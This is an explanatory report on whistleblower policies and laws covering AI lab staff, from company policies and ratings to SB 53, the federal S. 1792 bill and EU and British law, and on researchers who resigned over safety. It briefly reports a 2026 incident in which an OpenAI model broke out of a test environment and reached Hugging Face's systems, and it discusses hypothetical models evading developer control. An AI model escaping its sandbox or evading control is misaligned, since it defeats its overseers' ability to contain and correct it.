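Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in two respects. It gives at least 200 employees unredacted versions of its risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models. They can compare these with the published versions and object if the company has cut something important. The policy also bars non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. This makes Sam McCandlish's 2024 promise a standing rule and meets much of the letter's first request.

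The main limit is that the rules can cover too few concerns. Anthropic's detailed rules for these reports, published in December 2025, covered only suspected breaches of its scaling policy, so AIWI titled its response *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). If Anthropic loosens that policy, staff have fewer breaches to report. In 2026 it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell short, as Stelling and colleagues record, though it explained its reasons at length. An employee who thinks the company should pause may now have no breach to report, even if their argument is strong.

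Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes a forum for general safety concerns and an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services. When someone asked online how the anonymous line worked, one employee said that in practice they would just post in whichever Slack channel seemed most appropriate. That suggests a fairly open culture, at least for staff who expect sympathetic colleagues.

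### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

According to AIWI, none of the other three companies had published its whistleblowing policy as of January 2026, so outsiders can't trace their process for handling concerns in the same way.

xAI said in 2025 that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees, an answer recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025). This is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy also applies only to people who work for OpenAI. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found late in 2025 that Google DeepMind had no public-facing policy either (Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025)). Google's general code of conduct is public and forbids retaliation, but it isn't a procedure for settling whether a model is too dangerous to release.

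The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but said that Meta had undermined the policy by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to speak up will probably learn more from how the company has treated others who did than from its written policy.

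In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025) launched a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and then show that they work. More than 35 organisations and individuals signed up. Anthropic published its policy that December, and OpenAI expanded its own a month later, after AIWI sent it detailed criticism of the old version. AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. It is hard to know how much the campaign contributed, because OpenAI said it had already started the revision.

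AIWI also thinks that companies with unpublished policies are unlikely to have stronger ones than OpenAI's. That is plausible, since a company with a strong policy would have good reason to show it to job applicants, but some may keep strong policies private out of legal caution.

### Scores for speak-up culture

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve AI companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company had a strong "speak-up culture".

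| Company | Score | Commitments in its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, a route to the board, limits on non-disparagement terms |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 90% | Defined channels, anonymous reports, a promise to address them promptly |
| Microsoft | 75% | Existing channels, with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
| xAI | 75% | Protection for reporting breaches, including to government agencies about imminent threats |
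| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblowing policy, but no commitment against retaliation |
| NVIDIA | 10% | Almost nothing |
| Amazon, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Naver | 0% | Nothing that earned credit |

The word "culture" overstates what the researchers measured. They scored what companies had written in their frameworks, not how they treated people, and they acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice. OpenAI, for example, scored low although it forbids retaliation in its separate policy on raising concerns. The criterion counts for less than 1% of a company's overall score, so OpenAI still came second of the twelve companies.

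In the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to early June. Three of the four indicators in the "Governance & Accountability" category concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. Anthropic got a B in this category, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

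xAI did well in one exercise and failed the other. Its framework contains a good promise, but it hadn't published the policy behind that promise, and it didn't answer the institute's 2026 survey. The grade also reflects company structure, and reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, so the F isn't a verdict on whistleblowing alone. Nor are the reviewers all detached from the companies they grade. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. The published grades are averages, which limits any one reviewer's influence.

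### The case for reporting internally first

OpenAI strongly encourages, but doesn't require, staff to raise concerns inside the company first. One of its reasons is accuracy, because judging a safety concern is, in its words, a "high context endeavor". Colleagues can often explain within an hour why an alarming test result is less serious than it looks, or confirm that it is worse.

Internal reports can also get a faster response. A manager can postpone a launch the same afternoon, while an official would first have to learn what the model does and whether the law allows any action.

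The third reason is security. A useful report may describe a way past a model's safeguards or a weakness that would let someone steal the model. OpenAI also cites the implications of its technology for US national security to defend its ban on revealing trade secrets. These are good reasons to limit who sees a report, but they apply much less to a regulator that can keep secrets than to a newspaper.

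Most employees seem inclined to raise concerns internally first. Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first tried to resolve the matter within their organisations, according to *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. The share among all employees with concerns is probably higher, since those whose employers fixed the problem had no need to go to the SEC.

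AIWI nevertheless warns staff to see a lawyer before they report anything serious internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that more than nine in ten of the people bringing retaliation cases against companies under these federal laws had reported internally. The figure shows that reporting internally, as companies prefer, doesn't keep people safe from retaliation, but it doesn't show that internal reports are riskier than external ones. If nine in ten whistleblowers tell their employer first, they would make up about nine in ten retaliation cases even if internal reports were no riskier.

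The argument that reporting internally is faster also depends on the company acting quickly. OpenAI sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, though product launches usually have one.

### Missing figures on use and outcomes

Companies could answer much of this criticism by publishing figures on how their channels perform, but AIWI compared the labs' policies and found no lab that published data on outcomes. Anthropic sends its quarterly updates to its board. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention performance measures or regular reports on whistleblowing to the board, staff or public, though the company may produce them privately.

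Without such figures, outsiders can't tell a channel that works from one that nobody trusts. If a lab received no safety reports last year, it might have had no serious problems, or its staff might have resolved them in meetings or been afraid to use the hotline. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' policies.

A count of reports would be of little use on its own. It would help to know what share of reports were anonymous, how long reviews took, how many reports led to a change, and how many people who reported concerns later complained of retaliation. A company that had received only two reports might reasonably worry that these details would expose someone. It could avoid that by combining several years, or by letting an outside auditor see the cases and publish a general finding. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual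 outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether the results were good.

Retaliation is hard to measure because it may come months later, as a missed promotion. OpenAI says it may contact people 30 to 45 days after it closes certain cases to ask whether anyone has punished them. Its examples of such cases are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace, so it may not follow up with someone who reported a dangerous model.

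## What the law protects when staff report a danger

A company can change its whistleblowing policy at any time, and staff may be unable to enforce it. A statute is harder to change, and employees can sue under it.

Whistleblower laws differ in whom they cover, what those people may report, whom they may tell, and what they can win if the employer punishes them. A gap in any of these can leave someone unprotected. For example, a contractor who reports an obvious crime to the right official may have no claim if the law covers only employees.

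Two invented cases make the differences easier to see.

In a hypothetical case, a large lab in San Francisco has published a safety framework that promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. To meet a launch date, it releases a model without the test. An engineer who maintains the computers used for testing notices that the test never ran.

**The reckless plan.** The same lab later runs every test it promised. It then decides to let its newest model design and train the next one, with only a few people checking the work, and it describes this plan accurately in public. A researcher on the safety team thinks there is a 5% chance that the new model will escape human control and kill a lot of people.

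### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In late January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. Labs seldom publish how much computing they use, so staff elsewhere may not know whether the law applies to their employer.

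The special protections go to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include the theft of a model that leads to injury or property loss, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few people on the safety team, and LawAI expects a court may have to decide. The definition leaves out contractors, although labs often hire them to attack and evaluate models. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, but according to a California Assembly analysis, amendments removed them and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. One advocate of broader protection complained in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*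 that legislators had "winnowed" it down to certain people in certain parts of a company.

Covered employees may report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm also has to come about in one of these ways:

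- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under this definition, a model that might kill 49 people falls below the threshold, and so might one that threatens hundreds of people in separate accidents. LawAI also points out that a cyberattack of any size doesn't count if a human directs it. Employees can't easily tell whether the definition covers a new danger, and those who aren't sure that the law protects them may say nothing.

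Covered employees can take a report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal process. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. These rules fill some of the gaps in the companies' own policies. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing a review, but the monthly updates at least let an employee see when nothing has happened and consider reporting elsewhere.

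Anyone covered can use the internal process in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or breach exists. LawAI notes that someone could use the process properly, lose their anonymity and their job, and still have no claim under this section.

The law's remedies are better than its coverage. Suppose the lab fires the safety researcher three weeks after a report and blames a reorganisation. The researcher has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the researcher anyway. A court can order temporary relief before the case ends, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. When the court considers such relief, it must take into account the chilling effect on other employees, who may stay silent for fear of punishment.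 A researcher who wins can also recover legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is too small to matter to a large lab, so most of the deterrence has to come from lawsuits.

### The two cases in California

The engineer who noticed the skipped test probably isn't a covered employee, but California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects every employee in the state who reports a violation of law to a government agency or to a manager with authority over them. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so the lab broke the law by skipping the test. The engineer can report that violation without showing that anyone was likely to die.

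This protection depends on how the company worded its promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. An employee in a similar dispute would need only a reasonable belief that the company had broken its promise, but would still have to argue over the company's ambiguous wording.

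A lab can also promise less. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay on federal AI legislation, describes xAI as complying with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms, which leaves its staff fewer specific promises to hold it to. A company that wants to drop a test can amend its framework, publish its reasons and then release the model lawfully.

The researcher who objects to the reckless plan can't use section 1102.5, because the lab has broken no law. That leaves only SB 53's special protection. The researcher works on safety and so probably counts as a covered employee, and a model that escapes control is one of the listed dangers. But the statute doesn't say how probable a harm must be to count as "foreseeable and material". The lab's lawyers would call the 5% figure a guess, and the researcher would have trouble proving otherwise. An engineer on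 the product team or a contractor who raised the same objection would probably have no protection, even if the danger were obvious.

### Securities law and trade secrets

Two federal rules cover some of the same ground from other directions.

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible breach of securities law to the agency's staff, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that let departing employees complain to the agency but made them give up any whistleblower award.

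In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, barred disparagement with no exception for reports to the SEC, and made staff give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure papers.

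*The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, an appeal by KKC, a law firm that represented anonymous AI whistleblowers, calls the agreements of the firm's clients illegal, but the firm had an interest in arguing its clients' case. The exit release that Vox published in 2024 somewhat supports OpenAI's position because it let people give information to government agencies. But staff also signed other agreements, and the release's waiver of money looks a little like Monolith's. The resemblance is limited because the release covered money from OpenAI, while the SEC pays awards from its own fund. A year after the complaint, the SEC had announced no charge or settlement, but that is very weak evidence about whether the complaint was right because the agency rarely confirms its investigations.

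Securities law protects staff who report that a company deceived investors, so it covers a safety report only if the report also alleges such deception. If the lab had told investors that it tests every model, the engineer could report the skipped test to the SEC as a possible deception. The researcher couldn't report the reckless plan this way, because the lab described it accurately. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects staff at listed companies from retaliation if they report shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Staff at a private company such as OpenAI generally don't have this protection until the company goes public.

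The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report suspected lawbreaking. Employers have to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees when they sue an employee who wasn't told about it.

The engineer could therefore give the Attorney General an internal test log. The researcher is in a worse position, because a reckless plan isn't a suspected violation. SB 53 forbids the lab to retaliate for a protected report or to use a contract to prevent one, but it doesn't expressly grant immunity from a trade-secret claim. A lab that sued over a confidential warning to the Attorney General would look terrible and might well lose, but a lawyer couldn't promise the researcher that it wouldn't sue. The trade-secret immunity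 covers only liability, so it doesn't stop an employer from firing anyone.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would give AI staff their own federal whistleblower protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* by PolicySoup, a tracker of federal bills. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

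The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report either of two things, which the U.S. Senate text defines:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means.
- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

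The bill sets no threshold of 50 deaths. Its definition of an employer isn't limited to frontier labs, so it could protect someone at a hospital or a bank who reports a dangerous AI system. Staff could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or a colleague with power to act.

Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, they could go to a federal court and ask for a jury. The bill borrows its procedure from an aviation whistleblower law with a 90-day deadline for the first complaint. The bill allows years for the later court case, but someone who missed the 90-day deadline might be unable to bring one.

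A successful claimant would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Suppose a lab fires an engineer who earns $300,000 a year in salary and another $300,000 a year in newly vested shares, and the engineer earns nothing during the 18 months the case takes. Twice the lost salary would be $900,000. If the court also counted the shares as pay, the total would be $1.8 million at an unchanged share price. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis that supports the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that courts haven't settled how to treat unvested equity and ask Congress to mention it explicitly.

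Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't force the employee into private arbitration first. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes this as overriding non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which is true for reports to a regulator. But the bill gives no right to criticise the company on a blog, so a non-disparagement clause could still apply there. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to forbid contract terms that discourage reports, as Rule 21F-17 does.

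The bill would help the researcher in the reckless-plan case more than SB 53 does, and it would help the product engineer and the contractor in the same way. The main difficulty is the phrase about failing to respond appropriately, because the lab could point to two meetings and a memo and say that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues argue that whistleblowers would have to prove both a danger and an inadequate response, which they say no comparable statute requires. This may overstate the problem a little. The bill also protects reports of conduct that a person "reasonably believes" is a violation, so the researcher wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate. But the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a court would have to decide what one was before judging whether the belief was reasonable.

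The bill gives weaker protection for reporting the skipped test, because the lab broke a Californian law and, among breaches of law, the bill covers only federal ones. The engineer would have to argue that releasing the untested model was a substantial and specific danger, which might be hard if the model turned out to be harmless. In California the engineer could use section 1102.5 instead, but a contractor couldn't.

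The bill probably wouldn't stop a lab from retaliating against outside evaluators either. A researcher at an organisation like METR may see that a lab has reported only its flattering results, but the researcher works for the organisation, not the lab. The lab can respond by ending the organisation's access to its models. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. They cite the early years of Sarbanes-Oxley, when officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the person worked for a private subsidiary and not for the listed company. Congress later amended the law.

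A competing proposal in the House, the draft Great American AI Act, would protect only people who report breaches of federal law. Bullock says this adds little, since states such as California already protect reports of lawbreaking. The draft would also place a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI development, while creating similar federal duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. One sponsor's office has signalled that it may strengthen the whistleblower section.

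Trading state AI rules for federal ones matters to whistleblowers because they need laws they can report a company for breaking. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition backed S. 1792 but opposed accepting it in return for blocking state AI laws. If Congress removed SB 53's duties without replacing them, skipping the test would become lawful, and the engineer would be no better off than the researcher. The House draft would avoid most of that loss if its federal duties were as strong as California's.

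### New York, the European Union and Britain

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar transparency duties on frontier labs but has no whistleblower section. Staff there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects employees and contractors who report a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must normally try to tell their employer before going to an authority, except in cases such as imminent danger. LawAI notes that serious harm to a single person can be enough to meet the danger standard. The researcher would therefore have a better claim under New York's general whistleblower law than under California's AI-specific one.

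In the European Union, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. Protecting relatives would matter in San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI, according to LawAI. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. Staff can report internally or go straight to an authority, and the EU's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

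Whistleblower protection in the EU still requires a breach of law, but the AI Act makes one easier to find. Developers of the most capable general models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include loss of control. The researcher could argue that handing the next model's training to an AI with so little checking breaks that duty. The plan might therefore be illegal in the EU even if it breaks no law in California. It is much less clear whether someone employed in San Francisco could use the directive's protections, because each member state applies them through its own employment law.

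British law, which covers Google DeepMind's London staff, protects workers who reasonably believe that their report is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One is a breach of a legal obligation, including a foreign one, so a worker in London could report that a lab had broken SB 53. Another is that someone's health or safety is "likely" to be at risk, whether or not anybody has broken a law. A British appeal tribunal has read "likely" in this statute to mean more probable than not, however severe the harm would be, so a report that the reckless plan carries a 5% chance of an enormous disaster might fail the test. The researcher could answer that the plan already endangers people, just as speeding endangers passengers even if they arrive safely.

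| Law | The skipped test | The reckless plan |
|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | Protects any employee | No protection |
| SB 53's employee section | Protects covered employees | Protects covered employees if the danger meets the catastrophic threshold |
| Securities law | Only if the lab may have misled investors | No protection |
| Trade-secret immunity | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
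| S. 1792, if enacted | Only if the omission created a serious danger | Protects staff and contractors, subject to the "respond" test |
| New York's general statute | Protects staff and contractors | Protects them if the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU directive | Applies if the omission breaks the AI Act | Applies if the plan breaks the AI Act |
| British law | Protects workers | Depends on how a tribunal reads "likely" |

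### Telling a journalist

Suppose the engineer sends the missing test log to a newspaper as well as to the Attorney General. The log is accurate and of obvious public interest, but none of SB 53, section 1102.5 and S. 1792 lists journalists among the people to whom an employee may report. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to officials and lawyers, not to newspapers. The lab could fire the engineer for breaching a confidentiality agreement and perhaps sue.

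The leak could also weaken the engineer's protection for the report to the Attorney General. The lab would have to prove that it would have fired the engineer even without that report. It could argue that it fires everyone who sends internal files to the press, and a court might believe this if the lab had fired others for doing so.

The law sensibly treats the two recipients differently, because an official can check the accusation without making the lab's methods public. But this reason holds only if the official acts, which is doubtful for the reckless plan because the lab has broken no law.

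Under the EU directive, staff may go public if an authority hasn't acted within three months, or six in justified cases. They may do so at once if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. Britain also protects some disclosures to the press, under stricter conditions than for reports to a regulator. Gitau and colleagues want S. 1792 to protect public disclosure where reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch are among the co-authors, although their earlier guide advised American legislators against protecting public disclosure. They may have changed their minds, or they may be using the list of amendments to ask for more than they expect to get.

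### Whether the law should cover lawful conduct

The main argument for protecting reports about lawful dangers is that the law has not caught up with the technology. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body before anything illegal happened, which is when the warning would have been most useful.

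Governments also need information to decide what to make illegal. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thinks officials were caught by surprise and improvised. Earlier and better information might have led to a milder response, which would have benefited the company too. But nobody has shown that an employee was waiting to provide that information.

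Companies can object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague. The problem is worse at a frontier lab than in most workplaces, because many of the staff believe that the company's ordinary business could kill everyone. If that belief were enough to earn protection, almost any of them could write to a regulator about extinction risk and then claim that their next bad review was retaliation. Managers would struggle to remove people who were bad at their jobs.

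The standard isn't as loose as that, because federal employees have worked under it for decades. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. The government dismissed her, and the case lasted until 2011, when she won her job back. An appeals court set out what to consider: how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A general essay about extinction would do badly on the first two. The reckless plan would do better, since the researcher can name the model, the date and the missing checks, but the 5% estimate would remain open to attack. (Chambers had also spoken to a newspaper. The law for federal employees can protect that, while S. 1792 wouldn't protect an AI researcher who did the same.)

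The standard can exclude vague complaints, but seven years is a long time to wait for a ruling. Companies would face the same uncertainty and probably become slower to dismiss anyone who had filed a report. That would be a burden on them, though it is also partly the purpose of the law.

The objection about trade secrets is easier to answer. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in their secrets and argues that S. 1792 protects that interest while covering more people than California's law does. The bill safeguards secrets mainly by protecting only reports made to officials and colleagues. It also protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, which may exclude someone who broke into a colleague's account to get the evidence.

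Reports about security are a harder case, because some useful ones would also help a thief or an attacker. S. 1792 would let staff take such a report to any of the 535 members of Congress, and the bill has no rules about how their offices should store or share it. Some of those offices would be much easier for a hostile government to break into than a frontier lab. That is a good reason to give officials a secure way to receive these reports and to tell staff to use it for the most dangerous details, but not much of a reason to let the lab fire the person who sent one.

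## Researchers who resigned and said why

Most researchers who have publicly quit a lab over safety gave their reasons on X or in a newspaper, not to the officials named in whistleblower laws. Few accused a company of breaking the law, and few revealed much that outsiders didn't already know.

| Who | When | Main reason given | New facts disclosed | Company's reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
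| Jan Leike, co-head of OpenAI's superalignment team | May 2024 | Products had taken priority over safety | His team had struggled to get computing power | Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do | OpenAI dissolved the team and Leike joined Anthropic |
| Steven Adler, safety lead at OpenAI | Left late 2024, spoke January 2025 | The race to AGI was too risky | None | None in early reports | Nothing documented |
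| Mrinank Sharma, safeguards researcher at Anthropic | February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside, in a world "in peril" | Nothing specific | None in early reports | Nothing documented |
| Zoë Hitzig, research scientist at OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | None | OpenAI said it would label adverts and keep them from influencing answers | Nothing documented |
| Alex Turner, research scientist at Google DeepMind | July 2026 | A military contract without the limits he wanted | His failed attempt to change the contract | Google had already told staff that it "proudly" works with the military | He testified in New York under subpoena |
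| Jacob Coxon, researcher at Anthropic, previously at OpenAI | September 2026 | Both companies were racing to superintelligence | None in his post | Anthropic said it had always acknowledged the dangers | He gave up his Anthropic shares, politicians responded, and he testified in New York |
| David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team | October 2026 | Trial and error was no longer safe enough | He cited a known incident | OpenAI listed new security measures | Nothing documented |

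### Leike and the computing pledge

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, ran the company's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI much smarter than people. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

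Leike also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", meaning the computing power it needed for experiments. This claim could be checked against OpenAI's records, whereas outsiders can't easily check a complaint about priorities. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that the best explanation seemed to be that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously.

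The evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI broke its pledge. The pledge covered 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company gave itself four years to use it. The team could have been short of computing power for months without OpenAI breaking the pledge. But OpenAI closed the team after less than a year, and without figures on how much computing power the team received, the public can't tell whether the company was on course to keep the pledge. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

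### Adler, Sharma and Hitzig

Steven Adler left OpenAI late in 2024, after four years, and explained why on X in January 2025. He criticised the whole industry rather than his employer. "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today," he wrote, and he thought that racing made it less likely that anyone would find one in time. He argued that even if one lab wanted to be careful, others could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to go faster. He also wrote that he would miss many parts of the job, according to *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025).

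Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter is harder to interpret. He left Anthropic in February 2026, planning to study poetry, and his two-page letter described a world "in peril" from several crises, including AI. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, he wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The passage doesn't name a decision that Anthropic got wrong. A reader who distrusted the company could take it as a report that Anthropic was abandoning its principles, but it could also be read as a general reflection on working life.

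Two days later Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in The New York Times, with a much more specific complaint. She argued that ChatGPT's users had entrusted it with an unprecedented "archive of human candor", and that selling advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. OpenAI said it would label the adverts and wouldn't let them influence answers. Hitzig predicted that the company would eventually break this promise, but didn't accuse it of having done so already. Researchers could partly test her prediction by comparing the answers given to people who see adverts with those given to people who don't.

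### Google's military contract

At least two people left Google in mid-2026 over its Gemini contract with the US military. René Mayrhofer, a senior director who worked on Android security, called his departure "unavoidable" and said Google's leaders had abandoned their ethical principles, according to Telecomlive's *Google promised never to build AI weapons*.

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after months of trying to stop its Pentagon deal from inside. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* traces his campaign to January, when Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people and he began objecting to Google's sale of cloud services to the department. The campaign grew when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept contracts with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he asked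 many senior and respected people to act and nearly all declined.

Turner also sent Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. According to Turner, Google signed the contract while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). Google's policy staff may remember the review differently. If Turner is right, his case shows how little an internal objection can achieve, even when it reaches the head of the lab and includes detailed alternatives.

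Turner accuses the company of breaking its founding promise. Google could answer that it had dropped its weapons pledge more than a year before the deal, and that the contract still allows only lawful uses. People disagree about whether a company should set limits on a democratic government beyond those in law. But someone who joined DeepMind because of the original promise could reasonably feel misled, even though Google changed its policy publicly.

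### Coxon's criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026, partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, but resigned after four months. He evidently wanted publicity, since he gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting his reasons on X, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* points out.

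He posted late on Tuesday 8 September. Nolan reported that he posted on Monday, but Fortune (2026) later dated the post to 8 September, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that it was Tuesday.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. At OpenAI, he wrote, "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the stakes well, in his view, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him calling accepting this race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He argued that trying to solve alignment at such speed should require extraordinary confidence that there was no better course.

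Coxon was kinder to Anthropic in interviews. He told WIRED it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he didn't think it was currently cutting corners on safety, according to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026). He also told Axios he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. These remarks are consistent with the post if acting responsibly includes refusing to join a race that might kill everyone. He expected the race to eventually make companies "skip steps in the oversight process." He also thought people sometimes used excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead.

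His case therefore rests on a forecast, not on anything he saw Anthropic do wrong. He didn't think today's AI threatened civilisation, and he acknowledged that he wasn't revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. But he claimed that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public. That would be important if true, but readers can't check it because he didn't name them.

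Fortune's reporter complained that posts like Coxon's leave people anxious and unsure what to do next. Coxon proposed some remedies, though without much detail. He suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI first agree to restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors, and that wider international agreements could follow. He thought preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Each lab would need a way to check that the others were complying, which is hard when most of the work happens inside private data centres.

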